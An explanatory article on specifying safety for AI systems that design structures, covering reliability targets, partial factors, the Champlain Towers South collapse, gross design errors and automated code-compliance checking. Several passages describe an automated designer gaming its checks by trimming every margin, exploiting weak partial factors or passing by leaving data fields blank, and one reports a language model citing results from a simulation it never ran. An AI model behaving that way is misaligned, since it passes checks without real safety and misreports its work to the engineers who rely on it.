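# Safety specification for autonomous systems that build physical infrastructure

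## What has to be specified, and why structural errors appear late

A safety specification for a structure states in full what the structure must do, must not do and should minimise, in terms that a design can be tested against. Human engineers get most of this from building codes, drawings and contracts, and fill in the rest from professional habit. AI systems now draft structural designs and the calculations behind them, and robots have begun to do site work. An automated designer works from whatever specification it receives, so a gap that an experienced engineer would have filled without thinking can become a defect in the building.

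The problem is harder because a latent error, meaning a mistake in design or construction that has not yet caused visible damage, can remain in a structure for decades before it kills anyone.

### How a building comes about

A client and an architect decide what a building is for and how its rooms fit together. A structural engineer then decides where the columns, walls and beams go, which material to use and how thick each part should be. To do this, the engineer estimates the loads, which are the forces the structure has to resist, including its own weight, the weight of people and furniture, wind, earthquakes, and the pressure of soil and water. A part's strength is the greatest force it can carry before it fails. Engineers often call the load on a part "demand" and its strength "capacity", and they expect a failure when demand exceeds capacity.

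A limit state is a condition beyond which a structure no longer meets a requirement. A structure exceeds a limit state when it collapses, when a floor sags until the doors jam, or when it sways enough to make people ill. For each limit state, the engineer divides demand by capacity, and the ratio must be at or below 1. Codes require engineers to adjust their best estimates with partial factors, multipliers that raise the loads or lower the strengths, so that a design that passes has strength in reserve.

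Hand calculation is enough for simple structures. For the rest, engineers use finite element analysis, in which software divides the structure into many small pieces, writes equations for how each piece deforms under force, and solves all the equations together. The results depend on the loads, supports and stiffnesses that the engineer enters. The design is often stored in a building information model, a digital model whose parts carry data. A column, for example, has a size, a position and a grade of concrete, which software can check against the building code.

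In most places a licensed engineer signs the drawings, and a public authority reviews them in varying depth before it issues a permit. The contractor then builds from the drawings. Inspectors visit at set stages, such as after workers place the reinforcing steel and before they pour concrete over it. After people move in, many buildings go decades without another structural examination.

### What AI agents and robots do in late 2026

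Automation has gone furthest in design and analysis. *Generative AI-driven architectural and structural engineering designs* (Wang and Liao, 2026) reviews systems that learn from existing design data and finds that they are gradually becoming able to lay out and size structural components. Work on designing the architecture and structure together remains limited. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on language models now write and run finite element code and automate code-compliance checks. These agents are still at the research stage. In Jiang and colleagues' main experiment, no pairing of agent and language model passed the full set of checks on more than about 36% of its answers.

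Robots on construction sites usually do one task each, such as printing concrete walls, laying blocks, tying reinforcing bars or drilling holes, while people set up the work and watch it. Having machines take a project from the client's brief to a finished building without human help remains a research aim. Human engineers still provide the required signatures, and human officials still issue the permits.

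### Specification, world model and verifier

AI safety researchers have their own account of what it takes to show that a system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide it into three parts:

- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The world model describes, also mathematically, how the system affects its surroundings, and it has to represent what nobody knows for certain.
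- The verifier produces evidence, open to audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The evidence can be a formal proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer. They also say that the specification should encode levels of risk that society has chosen, ideally by collective deliberation. In their view, the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and overstate the danger where it has to simplify.

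Structural engineers already work in roughly this way. The code serves as much of the specification, the structural analysis with its assumed loads is the world model, and the checking engineer or official is the verifier. Jiang and colleagues write the arrangement out for software. They turn each code limit into a margin, which for an upper limit is

margin = (limit − demand) / limit

and a design satisfies the code checks only if its smallest margin is zero or more. If the code lets a storey lean by 10 mm and the analysis predicts 8 mm, the margin is 0.2. A physics program computes the margins, and the language model that proposed the design has no say in them.

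A safety proof holds only relative to its world model. If the steel in the modeled slab is three-quarters of an inch below the surface but workers set it at two inches, the proof no longer applies to the slab they built.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to explain why testing is not enough. A million miles without a test driver stepping in suggests a failure rate below about one per million miles, but only while the roads and the other drivers stay as they were. Over long periods conditions drift, and the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create new ones. They also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with cutting the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

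The bridge figures are striking, but theory alone cannot explain them, because materials, codes and inspection changed over the same period. Missing theory is also not the usual problem now. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, cite the older Bragg Report, which found hardly any failures that lay beyond the technology of its day. Most of the literature they review attributes failures to human error, and they complain that investigators tend to stop there without asking what in the project led people to make the mistake. A verifier for building design therefore has to catch ordinary mistakes as well as errors of theory.

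The best-funded follow-up to the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began with the hope of building consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies the system's behaviour. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis written in May 2026, programme director Ammann explains that the programme changed course partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers now seemed less likely. AI had also progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18m from training models to tools with which AI agents can produce formally verified work. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow, and it ends in 2027. The thesis lists construction scheduling among its possible applications, but not structural design. As machines take over the proving,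 Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit with care. This applies directly to structural design as well.

### Champlain Towers South

Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of 136 flats with a penthouse on top, opened in Surfside, Florida, in 1981. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 24 June 2021, the middle and east parts collapsed, killing 98 people. There had been no storm or explosion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent five years on the technical investigation and released its findings in June 2026.

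The collapse started beside the tower, in the pool deck, a flat concrete slab that rested directly on the columns of the garage below. Such a slab can fail by punching shear, in which it cracks in a cone around a column and drops. NIST (2026) concluded that one connection failed in this way about three weeks before the collapse and a second about one week before. The slab sagged an inch or two but stayed up because it could pass its load to neighbouring columns. On the night of 24 June, the connections at those columns failed too. As the deck broke away from the tower, it tore concrete out of two joints that carried the columns above. Within minutes the joints crushed and the tower came down.

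The deck had been too weak from the start. A structural design firm hired by NIST checked the original drawings against the codes of the time and found shortfalls throughout the deck, both in bending and at the columns. In some places the design had less than half the strength the code required. Fadden, Iodice and Klein (2025), working for insurers and the condominium's receivership, reached a similar result in *The Champlain Towers South Collapse*. They calculated a ratio of demand to capacity of 1.7 for punching at the worst column and up to 2.0 for bending, where the code permits at most 1.

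Construction took away more. The drawings put the top layer of steel three-quarters of an inch below the surface, and NIST generally found it about two inches down. That sounds minor, but the code formula shows why it matters:

punching capacity = 4 × √f′c × b₀ × d

Here f′c is the compressive strength of the concrete in pounds per square inch, d is the depth of slab that works with the top steel, and b₀ is the length of the assumed failure line around the column. According to Fadden and colleagues, the misplaced steel cut d from 8.125 inches to 7. That change alone lowers capacity by 14%, and the loss is greater once b₀ shrinks with it. Steel was also missing at columns. At one that NIST illustrates, two bars crossed in each direction, although the drawings called for four.

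The formula was also flawed, so a designer could have followed it exactly and still produced a weak deck. Fadden and colleagues note that the factor of 4 can be too high for slabs with as little top steel as this one, and that tests have shown values as low as 2.

The deck also carried extra load from planters that the design drawings did not show and from pavers on a bed of sand, which were added in a 1996 renovation. So the specification contained an unsafe rule, the world model described a lighter deck with better-placed steel than the real one, and no verifier stopped a design that had half the required strength in places. No available records show whether the design engineer approved the changes to the steel or whether inspectors noticed them.

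### Why it took forty years

The deck's spare strength hid the mistake. Fadden and colleagues repeated their punching calculation for the deck as it stood at the time of collapse, using measured concrete strength and omitting the code's factors, and the ratio was about 0.85. A deck can fail its code check badly and still stand because the reserve meant for ordinary variation in loads and materials absorbs the error. (Fadden and colleagues add that three effects left out of the calculation, including the weakening of concrete under sustained load, would push the ratio well above 1.) Ren and colleagues explain that partial factors do not account for human error. A large enough reserve covers some errors, but it does not limit their number or size.

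Much of a structure is also hidden once it is finished. Concrete covers the steel, and waterproofing and tiles cover the concrete. NIST determined how deep the steel lay by measuring pieces of the fallen deck.

Some structural errors cause failure only under a load that may never occur. Many codes design for an earthquake with a chance of about 1 in 475 of being exceeded in any year. The probability that a building goes 50 years without an earthquake stronger than that is (1 − 1/475)⁵⁰, or about 0.90, so a building that could not survive its design earthquake would still be standing at age 50 about nine times in ten. By contrast, NIST found no sudden overload or other trigger on or just before the day Champlain Towers South collapsed.

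NIST believes that slow deterioration, most likely corrosion of the steel, used up the remaining safety margin. Fadden and colleagues are less sure because they saw only limited corrosion. NIST graded hundreds of steel samples and found moderate to heavy corrosion near the critical connections, but it recovered few samples from the connections themselves, so its evidence there is indirect. NIST argues that the rival explanation, weakening of the concrete under sustained load, cannot account for a delay of decades, though it may have determined the day of the failure. Both teams mainly blame the design, the construction and the added load.

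The deck slab did show signs that it was failing, but nobody recognised them in time. A photograph from November 2020 shows mineral deposits where water had run down one of the two columns that later punched through, and in June 2021 a planter wall cracked and a gate jammed.

### What this means for an AI designer

A person or machine-learning system that learned structural design from outcomes alone would have counted Champlain Towers South as a success for the forty years before it collapsed. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with software, where a programmer can discard a faulty program and generate another within seconds.

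Waiting for more data does not help much. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that buildings from its system collapse less often than once in a million building-years, a developer would need about three million building-years without a collapse, by the statistical rule of three. Ten thousand buildings would take 300 years to reach that total, and the developer would have replaced the system many times by then. Training on existing designs is also unreliable, because the system cannot distinguish a sound design from one whose error has not yet appeared.

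Developers therefore train and judge these systems on substitutes for safety: margins against code limits, simulated storms and earthquakes, an engineer's approval, and sometimes another language model's opinion. These substitutes are usable because they give results in seconds or days, but each can fail to match actual safety in some cases, as the punching formula did. An automated designer may also rely on them more than a person would. In the task that Jiang and colleagues set, the ideal design satisfies the constraints with the least concrete. Engineers often make a slab or column larger than required, and the extra material sometimes compensates for a mistake elsewhere. A system that trims every member to the limit removes that surplus, leaving nothing extra to offset an error in the limit or the analysis.

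## Setting an acceptable chance of failure

No structure is certain to stand, because loads vary from year to year and concrete and steel vary from batch to batch. Ruling out failure would take unlimited material, so code writers choose an acceptable chance of failure and set rules that keep ordinary designs near or below it. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) reports that codes had no formal targets for this chance before 1970 and acquired them only after 1985.

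The actual risk of dying in a structural failure is low. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, gives British figures for the early 1970s, when structural failures killed about 14 people a year, roughly half of them during construction. An average person's risk was about 1 in 10 million per year, far below the risk of dying in an accident at home.

### The reliability index

Let S be the largest load on a single member, such as a beam, during a fixed period (usually 50 years), and let R be the member's strength in the same units. The member fails if S exceeds R. Nobody knows either value in advance, so engineers give each one a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the value scatters around the mean.

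If S and R are independent and both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the margin R − S follows it too. Its mean is μR − μS and its standard deviation is √(σR² + σS²). The reliability index, β, is the mean margin divided by that standard deviation:

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, where the beam fails. The chance of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A β of 2.3 corresponds to a failure chance of about 1 in 100, 3.1 to 1 in 1,000, 3.7 to 1 in 10,000 and 4.3 to 1 in 100,000. When the distributions are not normal, engineers calculate the failure probability Pf another way and convert it with β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf). That formula is the general definition of β in *Reliability*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international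 expert group.

Suppose the mean load is 90 with a standard deviation of 18, and the standard deviation of the strength is 10% of its mean. With a mean strength of 150,

β = (150 − 90) / √(15² + 18²) = 60 / 23.4 ≈ 2.56

and the beam has about 1 chance in 190 of failing, even though its average strength is two-thirds higher than the average load. Reaching β = 3.8 takes a mean strength of about 189. The failure chance is then about 7 in 100,000. An extra 26% of strength has made failure about seventy times less likely.

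### Choosing the target

European codes set the target according to the deaths and financial losses a failure would cause. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the European standard on the basis of structural design, sorts structures into three consequence classes and recommends a minimum β for each.

| Consequence class | Typical buildings | Minimum β over 50 years | Calculated chance of failure |
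|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 (low) | Farm stores, greenhouses | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| CC2 (medium) | Homes, offices | 3.8 | about 1 in 14,000 |
| CC3 (high) | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | about 1 in 120,000 |

The required value of β depends on the period it covers. For homes and offices, EN 1990 also gives a one-year figure of 4.7, which is equivalent to 3.8 over 50 years if each year's largest load is independent of the others. A specification for an automated designer has to state both the number and the period, or the designer may aim for a failure probability about fifty times too high or too low.

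The second generation of the standard adds one class below these three and one above. In *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, Formichi (2025), speaking as chair of the responsible committee, describes 3.8 as the central reference value and leaves the actual target to national authorities. The UK will not withdraw the older generation until 30 March 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards*, so engineers will use both for some time.

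The American loading standard, ASCE 7, also takes account of how a structure would fail. For an ordinary building over 50 years, excluding earthquakes, its target reliability index is 3.0 if failure is gradual and stays local, 3.5 if it is either sudden or widespread, and 4.0 if it is both. A guideline from Nordic regulators, reproduced by Thoft-Christensen, similarly allows a serious failure a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 if the material stretches and keeps some reserve strength, but only 1 in a million if it breaks without warning. Punching shear, which began the collapse of Champlain Towers South, belongs at the strict end of such a scale.

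JCSS's *Target Reliability* bases its targets partly on the cost of making a structure safer. For a building with moderate consequences of failure, the one-year target reliability index is 4.4 where extra strength is cheap, 4.2 in the normal case and 3.3 where extra strength is very expensive, as it would be on the Moon. The normal case allows a failure chance of about 1 in 100,000 per year, roughly ten times what EN 1990 allows for a home or office. Part of the gap arises because the JCSS figure covers the whole structure or its dominant weakness, while the EN 1990 figure covers a single member. Even so, experts have set quite different targets for similar buildings.

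Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose such risk levels by deliberation. Writers of structural codes usually take a more modest approach, setting targets that mostly reflect the risk people have already tolerated. Thoft-Christensen recommends using the average failure probability of structural members that satisfy the existing codes, weighted by how common each type is, provided that even the least reliable type has performed well in service.

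### How partial factors carry the target

Few engineers ever calculate β. They apply partial factors, which code writers have worked out in advance from the target. EN 1990 contains a recipe for doing this. The code writer picks a design load so high that S exceeds it with probability Φ(−0.7β), and a design strength so low that R falls short of it with probability Φ(−0.8β). For the example beam and a target of 3.8:

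design load = 90 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 18 ≈ 138

design strength = μR × (1 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10) ≈ 0.70 × μR

The beam passes if its design strength is at least 138, which requires a mean strength of about 198. This is slightly more than the exact answer of 189 because 0.7 and 0.8 are fixed values meant to cover many different cases, and here they are conservative.

A partial factor then converts the characteristic value, which the engineer can look up, into the design value. If the characteristic load is the value that S exceeds 5% of the time, about 120 here, the load factor is 138/120, or about 1.15. The same steps give a factor of about 1.20 on strength. EN 1990 recommends 1.35 on permanent loads, such as a building's own weight, and 1.50 on variable loads, such as wind, snow and people. Most of these values come more from long building experience than from theory.

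One small set of factors has to serve steel, concrete, timber and masonry under every mix of loads, so it cannot hit the target everywhere. Calibration means looking for the set that misses by the least. Thoft-Christensen describes the steps: code writers decide which structures the code will cover, choose probability models for the loads and strengths, give each type of member a weight wᵢ for how often it occurs, and then find the factors that minimise

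Σ wᵢ (βᵢ − β_target)²

where βᵢ is the index that member type i ends up with.

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, tested the present factors on 810 design cases, sizing each to just meet the code and calculating its β. With the simplest of the three permitted load formulas, the weighted average was 3.74, near the target of 3.8. Single cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from a failure chance of about 1 in 120 to about 1 in 300,000. Using separate factors for each kind of load (1.19 for permanent loads, 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for people and furniture) roughly halved the scatter. Köhler and colleagues caution that the absolute values depend on their assumptions, and they know of no rise in real failures under the current factors.

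The committee kept 1.35 and 1.50 anyway. Formichi quotes the reasons from a 2024 background report by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*: the theory behind the new values is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need for change, and the economic effects could be far-reaching. This is a sensible compromise for human designers, but an automated designer that minimises weight may drift towards the materials and load mixes for which the fixed factors provide the least safety margin. Its designs could then pass every check with a β well below 3.

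### What the number leaves out

EN 1990 describes its failure probabilities as notional, meaning that they are used to compare designs and calibrate codes and need not match real failure rates. They can differ from real rates mainly because they exclude gross errors, such as a wrong load, a missing column or a misread drawing. Formichi points out that the new edition keeps this exclusion. The JCSS targets apply to structures as designed, even if the contractor builds something different.

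A wider bell curve cannot account for blunders because, as Thoft-Christensen explains, a gross error is a separate event that replaces the engineer's assumed curve with a different one. In one of his examples, a steel member has a β of 3.02, which means a failure chance of about 1 in 800. If a supplier delivers a weaker grade of steel, the mean strength drops from 380 to 280 newtons per square millimetre, β falls to 1.00, and the failure chance rises to about 1 in 6. The original calculation would not reveal the change. Gross errors can also occur in the load estimate. Thirty-three people died when the Hotel New World in Singapore collapsed in 1986. Its structural engineer had left the building's own weight out of the calculation, as Love, Lopez and colleagues (2011) recount in *What Goes up, Shouldn't Come down*.

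Surveys of failures suggest that such blunders cause most of them. Love and colleagues cite the best-known survey, Matousek and Schneider's 1976 study of some 800 cases, for the finding that gross errors cause 80 to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other civil engineering structures. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (Ellingwood, 1987) also attributed most failures, and most of the cost of damage, to errors in planning, design, construction and use. It noted that the new American design method, based on probability, still did not account for these errors. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* (Brehm, Hertle and Wetzel, 2017) reported that the loads and strengths had not been unusual in the clear majority of cases. The errors are often elementary. In a British study of 120 building failures that Thoft-Christensen summarises, lack of experience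 contributed to over 60%, and in about half the main cause was that someone had not understood the design principle involved.

These percentages should be read with care. Later papers often repeat the older surveys, so these papers add less evidence than a fresh sample would. Many countries don't require anyone to report a failure that injures no one, and deciding what counts as a gross error is partly a matter of judgement. Most importantly, the surveys cover only failures, so they show how many failures involved an error but not how many sound-looking buildings contain one.

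The example beam helps to connect the two. Suppose that 1 design in 100 hides an error that cuts strength by 30%. For such a design the mean strength is about 132 instead of 189, and

β = (132.5 − 90) / √(13.2² + 18²) ≈ 1.9

which gives a failure chance of about 2.9%, or 1 in 35. Across all designs the chance is

0.99 × 0.00007 + 0.01 × 0.029 ≈ 0.00036

or about five times the figure that the code calculation promises. The faulty 1% of designs would account for about 80% of the failures. The inputs are invented, so the agreement with Matousek and Schneider proves nothing about real error rates, but it does show that errors need not be common to dominate the failure statistics.

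Raising the target reduces the chance of failure by less than the formula predicts. A β of 4.3 requires a mean strength of about 208 and cuts the calculated chance of failure by a factor of more than eight. With the same errors present, the overall chance drops only by a factor of about four, to 9 in 100,000, ten times the calculated figure. If a worse error halves the strength, even the stronger beam fails about a quarter of the time. This may be why EN 1990 recommends closer supervision and inspection over larger load factors for its highest class, although many errors go undetected even with checking.

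### Spare strength that nobody planned

*Utilization of structural steel in buildings* (2014) measured how far ordinary beams exceed what the code requires, using 23 steel-framed designs from leading British consultancies. For each of more than 10,000 beams, Moynihan and Allwood divided the demand by the capacity the code allows and took the highest ratio from six kinds of check. The average was 0.40, or 0.54 when heavier beams counted for more. Beams were oversized mainly because of labour costs. A building with only a few beam sizes is cheaper to detail, fabricate and put up, so designers use one size in many places where a lighter one would do.

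Moynihan and Allwood think this steel adds nothing to safety, and they want designers to remove it because making steel causes about 9% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industrial processes. They would be right if no design contained a gross error, but the spare steel makes a beam with such an error less likely to fail. If the designer of the example beam uses only 80% of its capacity, its mean strength is about 237. The 30% error then leaves β at about 3.1 instead of 1.9, and the faulty beam fails about 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 35. If 1 design in 100 contains the error, trimming every beam so that it uses 100% of its capacity instead of 80% raises the overall chance of failure more than thirtyfold, even though every beam passes the code check before and after the trimming.

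An optimiser will trim in this way unless the specification forbids it, and human designers sometimes do the same. On one office floor in the British sample, the average ratio was 0.90. Unplanned surplus is also a poor safeguard, because it ends up wherever it happened to save labour. About 18% of the beams had ratios above 0.80, and spare steel in a beam does not strengthen a weak connection at its end. A specification could restore some of the surplus as a stated reserve at the members and joints whose failure would bring down others. This would use less material than today's practice, and an optimiser would keep the reserve because it would be part of the constraint.

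### One error in ten thousand buildings

The second difficulty with automated design comes from scale. Suppose there are 10,000 buildings, each as reliable as the example beam, and the chance of an error that removes 30% of the strength is still 1%.

If separate firms design the 10,000 buildings and err independently, about 100 of the buildings will contain the error, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Over 50 years, about 3.6 of the 10,000 will fail on average. If one AI system designs all of them instead, there is a 1% chance that it has the fault and repeats it in every building, in which case about 290 will fail over the same period. Otherwise, no building has the error, and fewer than one building will fail on average.

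The average is 3.6 failures in both cases, so a target stated as β, or as any average failure rate, does not distinguish between them. A specification for a widely used design system must also limit the chance that many structures share the same weakness.

The contrast is overstated in two respects. First, human designers can repeat one another's mistakes because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same codes. The unsafe punching formula behind the Champlain Towers deck was available to every engineer who used that code. Thoft-Christensen has a separate category for failures caused by the ignorance of the whole profession, with metal fatigue and the decay of concrete made with high-alumina cement as past examples, and also lists a mistake in a computer program among the typical gross errors. Mistakes can also repeat within a single structure. When the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis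 collapsed, investigators found 24 connecting plates with only half the thickness they needed, according to Love and colleagues. Second, an AI system would probably make a given mistake only under certain conditions, such as in flat slabs with heavy planters, and so only in some of its buildings.

A shared error is also easier to find and correct. With 290 failures over 50 years, or five or six a year, investigators would soon see the pattern and owners could strengthen the remaining buildings. Errors by separate firms have to be found one at a time. A shared mistake in earthquake design lacks this advantage because it stays hidden until an earthquake tests every affected building in the region at once.

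### Agents that calculate reliability

Partial factors deliver the target only on average, so a designer could calculate β directly for each important member. The calculation takes specialist training, but researchers have begun to automate it. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a problem in plain language and returns β and the failure probability. One language-model agent directs incoming messages, and others extract the variables and the failure formula, choose a method, write the code and explain the result. An ordinary program runs the code, so no language model calculates the results. The system pauses at set points for the user to supply missing data or confirm a choice.

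Most of the difficulty is in choosing a method. The first-order reliability method (FORM) treats the boundary between safety and failure as flat near the most likely point of failure. It is fast, and exact for the example beam, but can be badly wrong where the boundary curves. Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random loads and strengths and counts the failures. It works for a boundary of any shape but becomes very slow when failures are rare. Special sampling methods exist for those cases, but the agent has to choose a method before anyone knows how rare failure is.

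Jeon and colleagues wrote 20 test problems by hand and obtained reference answers by simulation. The problems had 2 to 30 uncertain variables each and together covered 11 types of probability distribution. Their system produced a result for all 20, with a median error of 3.8% in the failure probability. When the system's main language model answered the same questions without tools, the median error was 76.6%. One of these answers gave results from a simulation the model had never run. Another underestimated the failure probability by a factor of more than 10,000.

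The system's two worst results both underestimated the chance of failure. For a bridge girder, it reported a β of 3.03 where the reference value is 2.00, which makes failure look about nineteen times less likely than it is. For an offshore platform, its estimated chance of failure was about eight times too low. The agent had chosen FORM in both cases. JCSS recommends that an approximate method should not overstate β by more than 5% of the target, which is 0.19 for a target of 3.8. These two results exceed that limit, while the other 18 stay within it. The median error of 3.8% is therefore a poor guide to whether an engineer can rely on any single answer.

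To improve the choice of method, Jeon and colleagues trained a small model on 150 artificial examples. It picked the reference category in 65% of the test problems, up from 40% before training. With only 20 problems, the gain is not statistically significant, and the trained model still recognised only two of the six problems that needed rare-event methods. The system has an option to refine a FORM result afterwards, which might have caught the girder error, but the tests did not include that step. All the models were small enough to run on local hardware, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

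The system also handles only one member and one failure mode at a time, and only where a formula describes the failure, so it cannot yet work with finite element models. It takes target values from presets and the model's judgement instead of a design code. The user has to supply the probability distributions for the loads and strengths, which is where a gross error would enter. For example, if the user leaves the planters on a pool deck out of the loads, the system will calculate β accurately, but for a lighter deck than the real one.

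## Turning a building code into rules a machine can check

A building code is the closest thing structural engineering has to a ready-made safety specification. It contains the partial factors chosen to achieve the target reliability and many requirements on dimensions, materials and layout. But it is written for people, so someone has to translate it before software can test a building model against it, a process called automated compliance checking. Researchers have studied this process for about fifty years, according to *Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking* (Zhang, Ma and Nisbet, 2023). Much of the average code still needs a human reader.

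### Two kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule fixes a dimension, material or method. A typical example is Section 1011.5.2 of the 2021 International Building Code, the model code behind most American building law, which requires stair risers to be between 4 and 7 inches high and treads to be at least 11 inches deep. A program can check compliance from the riser height and tread depth.

A performance-based rule states a required outcome but not how to achieve it. Clause B1.3.1 of the New Zealand Building Code requires buildings to have a "low probability" of rupturing, becoming unstable, losing equilibrium or collapsing during construction and throughout their lives. The clause does not define "low", and a building model does not store this probability, so checking the rule requires a calculation or simulation of how the building behaves.

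Many countries combine performance-based rules with prescriptive ones. *Computerising the New Zealand Building Code for Automated Compliance Audit* (Dimyadi, Fernando and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works in New Zealand. The law states how a building must perform, and the government publishes Acceptable Solutions, which give detailed specifications, and Verification Methods, which give calculations and tests. Officials must accept a design that follows these documents, but a designer may also satisfy the law another way. Software usually encodes the documents because they contain the numbers. A design that fails the software's check may still be lawful if it meets the law's performance requirements another way.

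### One clause, step by step

Clause 18.7.2.1 of the 2019 edition of ACI 318, the American code for structural concrete, limits how narrow columns can be in "special moment frames". These are frames of beams and columns designed to bend back and forth in a strong earthquake without breaking. The shortest dimension of the column's cross-section, measured through its centroid, must be at least 12 inches and at least 0.4 times the perpendicular dimension. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review*, Alnuzha and Bloch (2026) included a rule from this clause in a checking tool they built for Revit, a widely used design program.

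The translator first has to find the text that applies. An American state or city adopts one edition of the International Building Code, often with its own amendments, and that edition refers to a particular edition of ACI 318. A program that uses an outdated rule will run without an error message. The punching formula from the Champlain Towers example is one rule that has changed. For slabs without a minimum amount of shear reinforcement, the 2019 edition of ACI 318 multiplies the 2014 formula by √(2 / (1 + d/10)), with d in inches, whenever that factor is below 1. For a thick foundation slab of this kind with d = 20 inches, the factor is 0.82, so a program that still used the 2014 formula would overstate the slab's punching strength by about 22%.

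Next, the translator splits the clause into parts:

- Condition: the column belongs to a special moment frame.
- Object: the column.
- Properties: its shortest dimension b through the centroid, and the dimension h at right angles to b.
- Limits: b is at least 12 inches, and b/h is at least 0.4.

Part of a clause is easily lost when it is turned into a rule. The rule that Alnuzha and Bloch stored has only one threshold, 12 inches, and they ran it on all 203 structural columns in a sample model. Because the rule omits the clause's condition, it may flag columns that comply. It also omits the ratio, so it would pass a column measuring 14 by 40 inches, which violates the clause because its ratio is 0.35. The tool scored 100% on this rule, but the test could not detect anything missing from the stored rules, because Alnuzha and Bloch had worked out the correct answers by comparing the model's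 dimensions with the thresholds and conditions in those same rules.

Written as logic, the full clause is

for every column c: if c is in a special moment frame, then b(c) ≥ 12 in and b(c)/h(c) ≥ 0.4

In formal logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the frame-type field in the building model is blank, a program that reads a blank as "no" will find that every column satisfies the rule, even one only 8 inches wide.

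The translator then has to connect each term to data in the model. Revit has separate categories for structural and architectural columns. If a drafter puts a load-bearing column in the architectural category, a program that searches only the structural one will miss it. Alnuzha and Bloch deal with this by attaching rules to a general concept of a column that covers both categories. Property names vary as well. *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) describes a building model that stored the thickness of its slabs under the German word "Dicke", which the checking program did not look for. In another case, a stair's data gave a riser height of 0.55 m, about the height of a chair seat, while a second field in the same file gave a maximum of 0.18 m.

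Even with the right column and the right units, the program may measure the wrong thing. Many programs take an object's size from its bounding box, the smallest rectangular box that contains it. An L-shaped column whose legs are each 24 inches long and 8 inches thick has a bounding box of 24 by 24 inches, which passes easily. But a line through the column's centroid, parallel to one of the legs, crosses only 8 inches of concrete, well below the limit.

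Exceptions come last and can change many of the results. Another of Alnuzha and Bloch's rules requires window sills to be at least 36 inches high to prevent falls, but only where the drop outside exceeds 72 inches. Of 182 windows in one model, 48 passed, all because of conditions attached to the rule; 28 opened onto balconies and 20 were near the ground. A program that ignored these conditions could have reported up to 48 false violations, and designers who see many false alarms tend to stop reading the list.

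A checker needs a third result, besides pass and fail, for missing data, and existing tools do not always provide one. Alnuzha and Bloch note that an earlier system, tested on 130 clauses of the Norwegian building regulations, could not distinguish missing information from a violation. Solibri, which makes one of the most widely used commercial checkers, has a cloud service in beta that combines "Not relevant / not checked" into a single status. According to its manual, the service may also ignore types of rule it does not support. A user who filters the results to show only failures, as the manual suggests, would not notice that a rule had never run. When the designer is an automated system, "could not check" should block a design just as a failure does, because otherwise the system can pass by leaving fields blank.

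### How much of a code survives translation

The New Zealand project is one of the few to have taken real code documents through most of these steps. Dimyadi and colleagues translated 20 Acceptable Solutions, covering structure, fire, moisture and services, and two Verification Methods. Software extracted the text and split long paragraphs into sentences. Six specialists, including a fire engineer and an expert in computational logic, helped to write out the logic of each sentence by hand, marking it as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. A colleague reviewed each translation, and a program then checked it for undefined terms and faulty syntax. The finished rules were written in LegalRuleML, an open format for legal rules, and a key linked each rule to its source clause.

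Up to 80% of the text in New Zealand's prescriptive building documents could be encoded as rules. Only about half of those rules, covering roughly 40% of the text, could run in an automated check without human help. These documents are the most specific layer of the country's system. The performance-based clauses above them, such as the one requiring a low probability of collapse, would be much harder to encode.

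Drawings were rarely easy to turn into rules, and ordinary words also caused difficulty. For example, "under" describes a different relationship between two structural members than between a drain and a building. When several specialists translated the same document, they produced different logic, and the team had to agree on templates. The team also found errors in the source documents, including references to outdated standards and cases where following the Acceptable Solution for one clause meant breaking the one for another. No design can satisfy two contradictory rules, so an optimiser would either report that no solution exists or break whichever rule carries the smaller penalty.

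Zhang and colleagues say existing systems leave 53% of requirements to manual checking, mainly because of ambiguity. The figure is background to their own analysis of British guidance on hospital buildings, so its closeness to the New Zealand result may be a coincidence. Neither percentage weights clauses by how dangerous it is to break them, so a rule about toilet signs counts as much as one about punching shear.

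Structural clauses contain more numbers than most, but a strength rule usually compares a member's capacity with the force in it, and that force comes from a structural analysis, not from the building model. Dimyadi and colleagues allow for this by letting a rule call outside simulation tools. The reliability of the check then depends on the accuracy of the analysis.

### Ambiguity that regulators want

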